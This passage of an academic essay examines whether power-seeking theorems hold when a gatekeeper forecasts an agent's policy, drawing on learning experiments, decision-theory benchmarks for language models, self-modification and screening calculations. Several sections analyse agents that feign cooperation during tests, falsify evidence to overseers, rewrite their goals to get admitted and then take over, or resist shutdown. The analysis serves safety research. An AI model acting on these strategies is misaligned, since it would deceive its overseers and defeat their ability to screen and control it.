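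All this assumes that the learner has tried taking over. A learner that has never tried may cooperate indefinitely because its estimate for T is wrong. Its behaviour alone wouldn't show an observer whether it would still cooperate after trying T once.

### Learning that never settles

Theorem 2 describes what a learner can converge to, but a learner may not converge at all. In Death in Damascus, only an even mixture of the two cities is ratifiable, and an ε-greedy learner with little exploration left always strongly favours one city. Death is usually waiting there, so the learner's estimate for that city falls until the learner favours the other one. The learner keeps switching between the cities and earns close to 0 on average, while tossing a coin would earn 5.

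Softmax learners can randomize between actions, so Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy in this version is to flee with probability 2/3, which is also optimal. The temperature at step $n$ was $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means faster cooling. A run counted as converged if the learner's estimated value of fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. (Fleeing is worth about 6.67 under the optimal policy and 5 to an agent that always flees.) They did 20,000 runs for each $\alpha$ on a coarse grid, and 510,000 for each $\alpha$ on a finer grid from 0.5 to 0.55, because the curve had an unexplained kink at 0.5. The learner converged reliably only when cooling was slow enough.

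Slow cooling doesn't help in the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and one ratifiable policy, choosing each with equal probability. A softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it, and Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner almost surely never converges.

They suspect the same of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors but haven't proved it. The opponent chooses its move with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five softmax runs the policy showed no sign of settling, and in five ε-greedy runs the learner cycled through the three moves more and more slowly. An agent that always plays rock draws every game and earns 0, but this policy isn't ratifiable, because playing paper once would win. The only ratifiable policy, and so the only one a learner could converge to, is to play all three moves equally often. It earns −3,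 the lowest value of any policy in the game.

A learner that cycles through policies may have no final policy for the theorems to describe. Whether it seems to keep its options open can depend on when in the cycle we observe it.

### Valuing whole policies

Learners run into trouble in Newcomb's problem when they attach values to actions. A learner could instead try policies, record what each one earns, and choose the best. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider. At the gate, such a learner would find that asking and cooperating earns 5, while asking and taking over earns nothing. It would then cooperate inside without having to throw anything away.

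But an agent with two actions in each of a hundred states has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies to try. A neural network that predicts a policy's value could generalise from a small sample of them, but Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses among whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents that may lack good grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. The agent keeps a set of candidate models and judges each policy by its worst score across the set. A policy's score under a model is its scaled expected reward plus a constant. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the update adds their value to the constant instead of discarding it, which helps keep later choices consistent with the original plan. At every step, the agent evaluates a grid of policies,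 including randomised ones, picks the best and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the action and the policy.

Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the policy one-boxes with probability $p$, a predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ predicts one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 adds $10(2\alpha - 1)$ to the expected payoff from the opaque box and loses the 1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that an agent can plan correctly when it evaluates policies, which it could do without worst-case reasoning.

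The agent did learn in a different experiment, but that environment responded only to its actions. It had two arms to pull, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and it didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The comparison was with ordinary Bayesian agents, which began with a probability that the world was risky. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not playing the best policy from the start:

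| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning protects the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it lowers the agent's performance considerably when the world is usually safe. This tradeoff shows how caution affects the agent, but not how the agent would respond to a forecast. The implementation also handles only problems without states, so it can't yet represent an agent that first decides whether to disarm and then asks to enter.

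### What language models say

Developers often train language models by adjusting the policy directly, without estimating action values. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to future work, but a calculation suggests that the same problem can arise. Suppose developers train a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. They reinforce each sampled action according to how its payoff compares with the average. If a share $q$ of the samples cooperate, cooperating earns $2q$ on average and defecting earns $1 + 2q$. Training favours defection at every value of $q$ between 0 and 1, even though the average payoff, $1 + q$, falls as defection spreads.

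Researchers can ask a trained model about such problems directly. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, and colleagues released a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to one-box.

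Today's best models answer nearly all the factual questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%. They exclude the questions about attitudes from their index because a model can understand what every theory recommends without following any of them.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. In *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal poll from early 2026, the chatbots unanimously took one box in Newcomb's problem but also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. This combination fits functional decision theory better than causal decision theory or the usual reading of evidential decision theory. The poll's author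 suggests that the models may have learned these answers from people who write about decision theory online.

These stated views aren't fully consistent. Cooper looked at the questions where Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with evidential decision theory and set aside 16 that also test other things, such as whether the model accepts a particular argument. Evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of the remaining 17, so a preference for the functional theory can't explain the model's answers to those 13. In one case resembling the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, which Cooper thinks neither theory recommends.

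A model loses nothing by any answer it gives to a questionnaire, and nobody fills a box based on that answer. We can learn from the answers which arguments the model endorses, but they are weak evidence about whether it would give up an option in order to be admitted, or keep to a policy afterwards.

### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten decisions for each setting. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100%.

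Kundu and colleagues explain the rising pattern by supposing that if one player changes its action, the other makes the same change with probability $b$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation has an expected payoff of $2b$ instead of 1, so switching is better when $b$ exceeds 1/2. The written reasoning of many models fits this account. They mostly aimed to maximise their own payoff, and as the score rose they increasingly argued that a similar player would reason its way to the same choice.

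However, the scores were often poor evidence. Most models responded in much the same way whether the score supposedly came from questions about Newcomb's problem or from a personality test. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even cooperated because of scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised these as noise, yet still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. An agent that relies on such scores could be easy to manipulate, since showing it a high score may get it to cooperate.

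Cooperation in this game also doesn't show that a model would cooperate inside the building. In the game, the model chooses before it knows what the other player has done, so its choice can still be evidence of what the other player did. Once inside the building, the model would already know that the gatekeeper had admitted it, so its choice would no longer be evidence about that. To test whether a model keeps to its policy, an experimenter would have to reveal the favourable response first and then offer the model something to gain by abandoning the policy.

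Kundu and colleagues used results from earlier experiments to compare similarity scores with other ways of getting models to cooperate. Only contracts did as well as the best similarity scores. A contract can make defection unprofitable, much as Schelling's buyer did with his bet, so this comparison is more relevant to the question of giving up options. But agreeing to a contract that makes both players better off is a much smaller step than discarding a capability that would be useful in other situations.

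### Programs that read each other

Models can also write programs that play for them and can read each other's source code before moving. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program.

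Requiring identical text is fragile because a harmless change in wording would end cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes programs that instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. In theory, readable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) assumes that players may also submit programs that ignore their opponent, and notes that every pure equilibrium of the original game then survives. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, however well each can read the other.

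Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs were cooperative, some maximised their payoff, and some were deceptive. Because programs can be deceptive, an agent that can read another's policy may not understand it.

In these games, the model fixes its policy before the other program responds and cannot change it afterward. The games can therefore show which commitments a model chooses when the rules enforce them, but not whether it would keep a commitment it was free to break. They also give the model a reason to keep the option of defecting. A program that can only cooperate earns 0 against an opponent that reads it and exploits it, whereas the program that cooperates only with its copy earns 2 because it would defect against anything else.

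## Whether a larger model that includes the choice of policy restores the theorems

When a language model submits a program, the other program responds afterwards, so choosing a program is an ordinary action even though the program itself is a policy. A defender of the power-seeking theorems can treat every policy this way by adding an earlier stage at which someone picks the policy. Dependence on the policy then becomes dependence on an earlier act, which an MDP can represent. Bell and colleagues accept that an MDP can handle a predictor who foresees only the act, and this defence extends the idea to predictors of whole policies.

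### The enlarged model

The larger model has a new starting state with one action for each deterministic policy of the original NDP. Every later state is a pair $(s, \pi)$ of an original state and the chosen policy. The agent then follows $\pi$, and the next state is $(s', \pi)$ with the probability that $T(s, \pi(s), \pi)$ gives to $s'$. That probability depends only on the current pair, so the larger model is an MDP.

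In the larger model of the gate example, the agent first chooses among four policies. If the gatekeeper forecasts perfectly, the policy of asking and cooperating leads to C, and the other three lead to O. The proof steps that failed in the NDP work again. The state diagram shows which outcomes the agent can bring about, and the Bellman equation holds.

This defence is mathematically sound, but it restores less than it seems to. With independent uniform rewards, the agent's long-run POWER is still 2/3 before it chooses a policy. Whichever policy it chooses, only one outcome is then possible, so its POWER falls to 1/2. Because the first move selects a complete policy, no first move keeps more options open than another. The only result left is the earlier count, in which asking is strictly best for three of the six rankings.

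We also have to decide which rewards to permute. The enlarged model has a separate final state for each policy, so an agent that stays out but would have cooperated ends in a different state from one that stays out but would have taken over. If each of these states can have its own reward, permuting them is the same as permuting rewards among policies, and asking is best only half the time even with an open door. The enlargement then removes a tendency that the original theorem established. To keep the tendency, we must assume that goals concern only O, C and T, and permute only their rewards.

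An example from Turner and Tadepalli shows how much it matters what we permute rewards among. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we permute rewards among the moves, most of the resulting reward functions favour one of the other four, and the player dies. If we permute rewards among the later outcomes, most favour the ladder.

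The larger model has two further limits. First, the MDP theorems assume finitely many actions, but there are infinitely many randomised policies, so the first stage can include only some of them. Second, the gatekeeper might react to the first stage itself, for example by refusing agents that adopted cooperation only to get in. The result of choosing a policy then depends on the agent's rule for choosing policies, and the model needs another stage before the first. Each added stage lets the theorems apply again, but to a choice further removed from the agent's encounter with the gatekeeper. The regress ends only at a choice that nobody forecasts, so it matters who makes that choice.

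### An agent that rewrites itself

The earlier choice could belong to the agent if it can modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes such an agent formally. At each step, the agent picks an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. That policy then determines the next action and the next policy. A policy that always selects itself is non-modifying. The set of policies the agent can choose from can't include every possible policy, because a policy is a function that selects from that set, and there are always more such functions than there are policies in the set.

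Omohundro argued that agents will try to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions share it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) supports this with a proof that an agent won't alter its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that if an agent foresees how a modification would change its behaviour, and judges the future by its current utility function, then all its optimal policies are essentially non-modifying.

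Their proof assumes that an agent's self-modifications can't affect what it observes. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals have some integrity. A gatekeeper that forecasts the agent's behavior violates it. Suppose an agent prefers taking over (T) to cooperating inside (C), prefers C to being kept out (O), and would take over once admitted. It gains by installing a policy that cooperates inside and makes no further modifications. Rewriting its goals to rank C first would be just as good by its old goals. So when others can read an agent's goals, the agent may have a reason to change them.

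With self-modification in the model, the theorems about keeping options open have something to favour again, namely the power to rewrite oneself later. Whether they favour it depends on what the gatekeeper can see. The table lists the outcomes within the agent's reach:

| Before the check, the agent | She reads only its current policy | She also refuses any agent that can still rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|
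| Keeps the power to rewrite itself | O, C, T | O |
| Gives up that power | O, C | O, C |

In the middle column, the agent can install a cooperative policy, get in, and then replace that policy. Keeping the power to rewrite itself is strictly better for the two rankings that put T first and never worse for the others. In the last column, giving up that power is strictly better for the three rankings that put C above O and never worse for the others.

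An agent facing the stricter gatekeeper would also gain from control over what she learns. Suppose it can falsify the evidence she relies on, and she detects this with probability $d$ and then refuses the agent. If T, C and O are worth 10, 5 and 0, falsifying yields $10(1-d)$ on average and honest cooperation yields 5, so the agent falsifies if $d$ is below 1/2. If O is instead worth 5 and C is worth 0, falsifying yields $10 - 5d$, and the honest agent stays out and gets 5. This agent falsifies unless she is certain to detect it, because being refused also leaves it with 5.

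*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts something similar without self-modification. It argues that a misaligned policy would do what people want only while it expects supervisors to penalise it otherwise, and would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. A single unchanging policy can do this by cooperating in tests and taking over elsewhere. A gatekeeper who only tests the agent would admit it, but one who correctly forecasts its behaviour in the real building would not.

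The larger model recovers a version of the theorems for agents that can rewrite themselves. Most goals give such an agent some reason to control its own policy and other people's beliefs about it, or at least no reason not to. But when others can see whether the agent still has this control, the same reasoning can favour giving it up.

### When training makes the choice

Trained systems mostly get their policies from developers and a training process, so the person who scores the agent can affect its behaviour as much as the agent's own reasoning does. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises reward from an overseer, who sets the reward by computing the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and Oesterheld works out which one describes the agent's behaviour in which situations.

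Turner and Tadepalli's theorem suits this case well. They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. The theorem requires only a function from training parameters to the probabilities of outcomes, not an MDP, so the function can include a gatekeeper's reaction to the trained policy. This is the best form of the defence because policy-dependence no longer conflicts with any of the theorem's assumptions, though it can still affect whether a given training process meets the theorem's conditions.

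One condition is that each permutation moves the choice. Suppose training produces the policy that is best at the door for whichever ranking the developer specifies. With an open door, exchanging O with C and exchanging O with T both move the choice from staying out to going in, which gives the ratio of two to one. With a perfect gatekeeper, exchanging O with C still moves the choice, but exchanging O with T does not always move it. For example, the second exchange turns T > O > C into O > T > C, and the agent ends at O under both rankings. Only one permutation then meets the condition, so the ratio falls to one to one.

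The permuted parameters must also stay within the allowed set, which Turner and Tadepalli write as $\Theta$. If developers would never use a permuted parameter, or would never release the resulting model, that parameter can't count towards a tendency among the models that people encounter. The orbit therefore includes only the permuted versions that belong to $\Theta$.

Screening models by their predicted behaviour restricts this set. The counts below apply the condition to screening and are new calculations, not published results. Assume that all six rankings of O, C and T are equally likely before screening, that each model does what is best under its ranking, and that the door is open to anyone after release. If a developer rejects every model that she predicts will go in and take over, she removes the two rankings that put T first. Two of the remaining four favour going in and two favour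 staying out, so the original two-to-one tendency to go in disappears.

If the screen misses a share $m$ of the models that would take over, and wrongly rejects none of the others, the ratio of going in to staying out is

$$(2 + 2m) : 2 \;=\; (1 + m) : 1$$

and a share $m/(2+m)$ of the released models take over. A screen that also wrongly rejects a share $w$ of the harmless models makes the ratio $1 + m/(1-w)$ to 1, so needless rejections raise the proportion of dangerous models among those that pass.

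Results are much worse if there are many ways to take over. With a hundred of them, 100 of every 102 possible top choices are takeovers, and the ratio becomes $1 + 100m$ to 1:

| Share missed $m$ | One way: going in to staying out | One way: released models that take over | A hundred ways: going in to staying out | A hundred ways: released models that take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no screening) | 2 : 1 | 33% | 101 : 1 | 98% |
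| 0.1 | 1.1 : 1 | 4.8% | 11 : 1 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 : 1 | 0.5% | 2 : 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 0% | 1 : 1 | 0% |

If there are a hundred ways to take over, a screen that misses one in every hundred dangerous models leaves the same proportion of dangerous models as there would be with one way to take over and no screening.

A different screen shows that the ratio doesn't measure danger. Suppose the developer asks what each model would do if someone placed it inside, and rejects every model that ranks T above C. This removes three rankings, including O > T > C, although a model with that ranking would never have gone in. The remaining three are C > T > O, C > O > T and O > C > T. Going in is best for the first two and staying out is best for the third, so the ratio is two to one again, but every model that goes in cooperates.

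### Goals that fit the training record

These counts assume that all rankings are equally likely, but training surely makes some goals more likely than others. Turner and colleagues left extending their results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take this step by considering only "training-compatible" reward functions, meaning those under which every action the trained agent takes in the training states is optimal.

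They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit the training record. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. The other actions lead to states, some of which it can revisit indefinitely. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. This makes shutdown less attractive than in Turner and colleagues' model, where an agent receives the reward of a terminal state forever.

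Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, $r$ the reward for a state that the agent can revisit, and $v$ the discounted number of visits it can expect to make there. When the agent is far-sighted enough, $v$ is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, then $r_{\text{off}} \ge v\,r$. Exchanging the two rewards makes staying on worth at least $v\,r_{\text{off}}$ and shutting down worth only $r$, so the agent stays on unless the two options are tied.

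The exchange affects only states that the agent never saw in training, so the new reward function fits the training record as well as the old one did. This is how Krakovna and Kramar satisfy the condition that permuted parameters must stay in the allowed set. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ training-compatible goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown, which is a share of at least $n/(n+1)$, or 90% when $n$ is nine.

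This is a serious reply to the argument from screening. Suppose developers build a replica of the building and reject every model that takes over there. If a model can tell the replica from the real building, the two are different states. The test then constrains only what the model's goals imply about the replica, and still allows every permutation of rewards in the real building. A forecast could do better than a test, but only by using evidence beyond the behaviour developers have already observed.

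If a screen based on a forecast misses a share $m$ of the models that would resist shutdown, it lets through at least $nm$ of them for every model that would accept shutdown. With nine states, a screen that misses one in ten still lets through nearly as many models that would resist as would accept. For most of the released models to accept shutdown, $m$ must be below $1/n$.

However, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and their own CoinRun example is evidence against this. By their definition, the compatible set contains far more than the two natural goals, because it includes every reward function that fits the training levels, even if it assigns arbitrary rewards elsewhere. One such function rewards the agent for standing still whenever the coin is in a new place. A random draw would usually produce one of these arbitrary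 functions, and few of them would make an agent run reliably to the end of the level, as the trained agent did. Training seems to favour goals that resemble what it rewarded, and counting all compatible goals does not account for this.

A defender could answer that the natural goals also give an agent reason to avoid shutdown, since an agent that is off can't reach the end of a level. That is plausible, but the prediction then depends on the content of these goals and no longer on how many there are.

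Policy-dependence can also reduce $n$. The proof assumes that for each of the $n$ states, some policy reaches it with certainty and keeps returning to it. If operators forecast that a model will resist shutdown and confine it in advance, the states they put out of its reach no longer count toward $n$.

### The cost of the rescue

When a developer or a training process picks the policy, the theorem describes a population of possible models. In the example with one way to take over and a screen that misses one dangerous model in ten, 4.8% of the released models take over. This figure would help someone decide how strict the screen should be. It is only a starting point for judging a particular model that the gatekeeper has just let in, and any good evidence about that model's goals should outweigh it. In the enlarged model, the agent follows the policy chosen at the first stage after it is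 let in, but a real agent might not.

If the developer picks the policy to serve her own goals, the theorem on keeping options open applies to her. It suggests that she will want to keep the power to retrain or replace the model, unless a gatekeeper trusts only models that nobody can alter. It implies nothing about whether the model will tend to avoid being shut down.

Restoring the theorems this way also makes them depend on facts about designers, which the original versions did not. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers the original theorems' neutrality about designers a weakness. He argues that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and that a count of permuted reward functions shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. He grants that choosing good rewards may be hard, but says this needs a separate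 argument. Restricting the allowed set partly answers his objection, because screening is one of the choices designers make. But the results then depend mostly on $m$ and on the likelihood of each goal before screening, neither of which comes from the theorem.

Bostrom originally claimed that power is useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Tarsney points out that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment can give this claim only limited support. The enlarged model needs assumptions of both kinds: which policies the first stage offers, which rewards we may permute, what the forecaster can read, and which models people would release.

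## How often deployed AI systems face payoffs that depend on their policy

A forecasting gatekeeper matters in practice only if AI systems encounter something like one. Bell and colleagues believe that policy-dependence is commonplace when AI systems interact with people or with each other, but they think most real situations are only partly of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) goes further and claims that most decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like, because people look for signs of how others make decisions.

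These are judgements, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the frequency, either for AI systems in general or for any one kind. It isn't obvious what to count. Suppose a coding agent runs a compiler a thousand times and asks once for access to a customer database, and the owner decides whether to grant it by forecasting what the agent would do with the data. Only about one step in a thousand has a payoff that depends on the agent's policy, but the deployment still includes such a step. So both of Bell and colleagues' claims can be true.

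The number of steps that depend on the agent's policy is also a poor measure of their importance. At the gate, only the request to enter depends on the policy, but a perfect forecast at that one step is enough to stop every deterministic agent from taking over.

We can learn more from particular systems, which differ in who forms expectations about them and in what kind of policy does well:

| System | Who forecasts | From what evidence | What changes | What tends to pay |
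|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Other drivers | Encounters with similar cars, news | Right of way, travel time | Assertiveness |
| Recommender system | Users | Their own feeds, guesswork | Clicks, likes, viewing time | Depends on the system's objective |
| Pricing algorithm | Rival sellers | Past prices, knowledge of the software | The rival's price | High prices with a readiness to answer cuts |
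| Frontier model | Its developer | Tests | Release and access | Restraint |
| Copies of one model | Nobody | None needed | What the other copies do | Depends on the task |

### Self-driving cars

Bell and colleagues imagine a company that tests a self-driving car by choosing a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, so they treat the car the same every day. The careful style presumably does better, because fewer accidents make up for longer journeys. But if the company then sells many of these cars and makes them all careful, other drivers will learn this and cut in more often. Journeys will then take longer than they did in the experiment, which compared two actions while drivers' expectations stayed fixed. The company needed to compare two policies, because those expectations depend on the policy it chooses.

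Bell and colleagues regard Newcomb's problem as a simple version of this situation. Careful driving corresponds to taking both boxes, because it is the better action whatever other drivers expect, but the car does worse if they expect it. The car therefore benefits when other drivers expect it to be assertive, whereas a system facing the gatekeeper benefits when the gatekeeper expects restraint.

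Bell and colleagues cite reports from 2016 and 2020 of people bullying timid self-driving cars. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment with a simplified driving scenario, in which participants bullied the simulated car but repeated it much less when the car's policy punished them. However, a driver who stops after a punishment may be reacting only to what the car did. Holding back before any punishment would be better evidence that she was forecasting the car's policy.

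*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) also provides evidence from real traffic, using 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo robotaxis. In these recordings, human drivers cut in front of the Waymo 706 times and in front of other human-driven vehicles nearby 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other vehicles. Gaps under 10 metres were more common in front of the Waymo (68.0% against 51.8%), but gaps under 5 metres were less common (9.1% against 14.4%).

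Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will yield, or they may correctly judge that cutting in front of a car that brakes smoothly is less risky. In either case, the payoffs would depend on the car's policy, because drivers would be reacting to how they expect the car to behave.

The data fit policy-dependence but don't establish it, because they also fit explanations that don't involve it. As Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge, the Waymo keeps a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create the space that people cut into. Speed could also explain the result. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for the other vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign of exploitation, but a driver who is pulling away also needs less room. The gaps still differed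 (7.51 against 9.25 metres) when they compared vehicles that were travelling at similar speeds when someone cut in front of them, but this doesn't equalise how much faster the other driver was going. A better test would change only how the cars react when someone cuts in, and then give drivers time to notice.

Waymo wants its cars to drive in a "confidently assertive" way, as Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, explains in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). The cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake sooner, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). Bell and colleagues' example predicts a change in this direction. But Ludwick's stated reason is that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, which they would do even if other drivers had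 no expectations about them.

Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether regulators should want self-driving cars to vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers can't exploit them so systematically. In theory, a little variation would be enough. In the game of chicken with the payoffs given earlier, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If the car goes straight more than once in 102 encounters, the other driver does better to swerve every time. However, this assumes that she weighs a 1% chance of a crash correctly, and Bell and colleagues doubt that most people do. A manufacturer would also have to accept some crashes while drivers learned the new odds.

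### Recommender systems

Many people hesitate before clicking on a cat video because they expect their recommendations to fill up with cat videos. Bell and colleagues use this as another example of policy-dependence.

Suppose a user gains 1 from watching the video and loses 0.2 for each further cat video she is shown. She clicks if she expects two more afterward, but not if she expects ten. A system that would show ten never gets the click, so it never shows them. The recommendation is the same in both cases, and her reaction differs only because of what the system would do after a click, which may never happen.

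Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behavior based on how they expect an algorithm to use it. They built a music player and had 657 participants use it for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and told others that it would rely more on listening time. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone. Participants in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second group.

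Half of the participants had also heard at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues think these participants were training the algorithm instead of enjoying the music. This reaction increases the payoff for a system whose objective is to collect likes and reduces it for one whose objective is listening time.

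Since the songs didn't depend on what participants had heard about the algorithm, the experiment is good evidence that expectations change behaviour. But it can't show that a system's actual policy changes expectations, because participants believed a false description. If users' beliefs don't change when a platform changes its algorithm, a platform that stops showing people so many cat videos gets no extra clicks for it.

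Outside the laboratory, users have to work out the policy for themselves. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed forty users for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* and concluded that these users had an intuitive and fairly sophisticated understanding of recommender systems and used it to steer them. Nearly half of Cen and colleagues' participants reported doing something similar on the platforms they use. Some users browse in private mode or keep several accounts for different moods.

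*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to change other people's feeds. These surveys are the closest thing to a frequency estimate for any of the systems in the table. But they count people rather than recommendations, and someone who has done this once counts as much as someone who does it every day.

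Fedorova and colleagues also show that a platform can benefit from users' reactions to its policy. In their model, the platform learns too little about a minority's tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. Some mainstream users respond by engaging with niche items they don't especially want. If they do this enough, but not so much that the platform mistakes them for the minority, recommendations for the minority improve. The platform's recommendations become more accurate and it collects more engagement, even though the users may see what they are doing as a protest.

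### Pricing algorithms

A seller considering a price cut wants to know how its rivals will respond. If a rival uses pricing software, the response depends on the software's rule, not on the rival's current price.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that shows the difference. Two sellers take turns setting their prices, in whole numbers from 2 to 10. In each period, the cheaper seller sells one unit, which costs nothing to supply, and a coin toss decides ties. If both charge 10, each earns 5 per period on average.

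If one seller always charges 10, its rival does best to charge 9 and take every sale. If the seller would instead match any cut, charging 9 earns the rival 9 once and an average of 4.5 per period after that, so over a long run the rival does better to stay at 10. The seller charges 10 in both cases, but it earns nothing in the first and 5 per period in the second. The difference comes from how it would respond to a cut, even though no cut happens in the second case.

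Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyse a market in which only one firm has a pricing algorithm. That firm commits to a pricing rule that can react faster than its rival can. The rival knows the rule and maximises only its current-period profit. It charges more because the algorithm would quickly undercut a lower price, so the firms don't need to agree on anything. The firm with the algorithm can earn more than its share of what a cartel would make, and consumers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

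The environment therefore rewards a policy that looks restrained, because the algorithm keeps its price high and rarely has to undercut anyone. This works only because the algorithm would punish rivals that undercut it. As with the neighbours who share a lane, the agent gains from keeping a harmful option it seldom uses.

In an extension of the model, the rival knows nothing about the algorithm and adjusts its price by trial and error, seeing only its own prices and profits. Prices still rise above the competitive level. Whenever the rival tries a lower price, the algorithm quickly lowers its own, so the rival gains few customers and concludes that price cuts are unprofitable. The payoffs here are not policy-dependent, because the rival reacts only to what the algorithm has done, and a model can include the rival's current price in the state. We therefore can't determine from a high price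 alone whether anyone has forecast a policy.

This makes data from real markets hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but prices didn't change where a station had no local competitor. This suggests that the software works by affecting competition and not just by estimating demand better. In an earlier paper, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay found that online retailers with faster software respond quickly to price changes by slower rivals. Both findings could arise whether rivals forecast the rule or only learn from experience.

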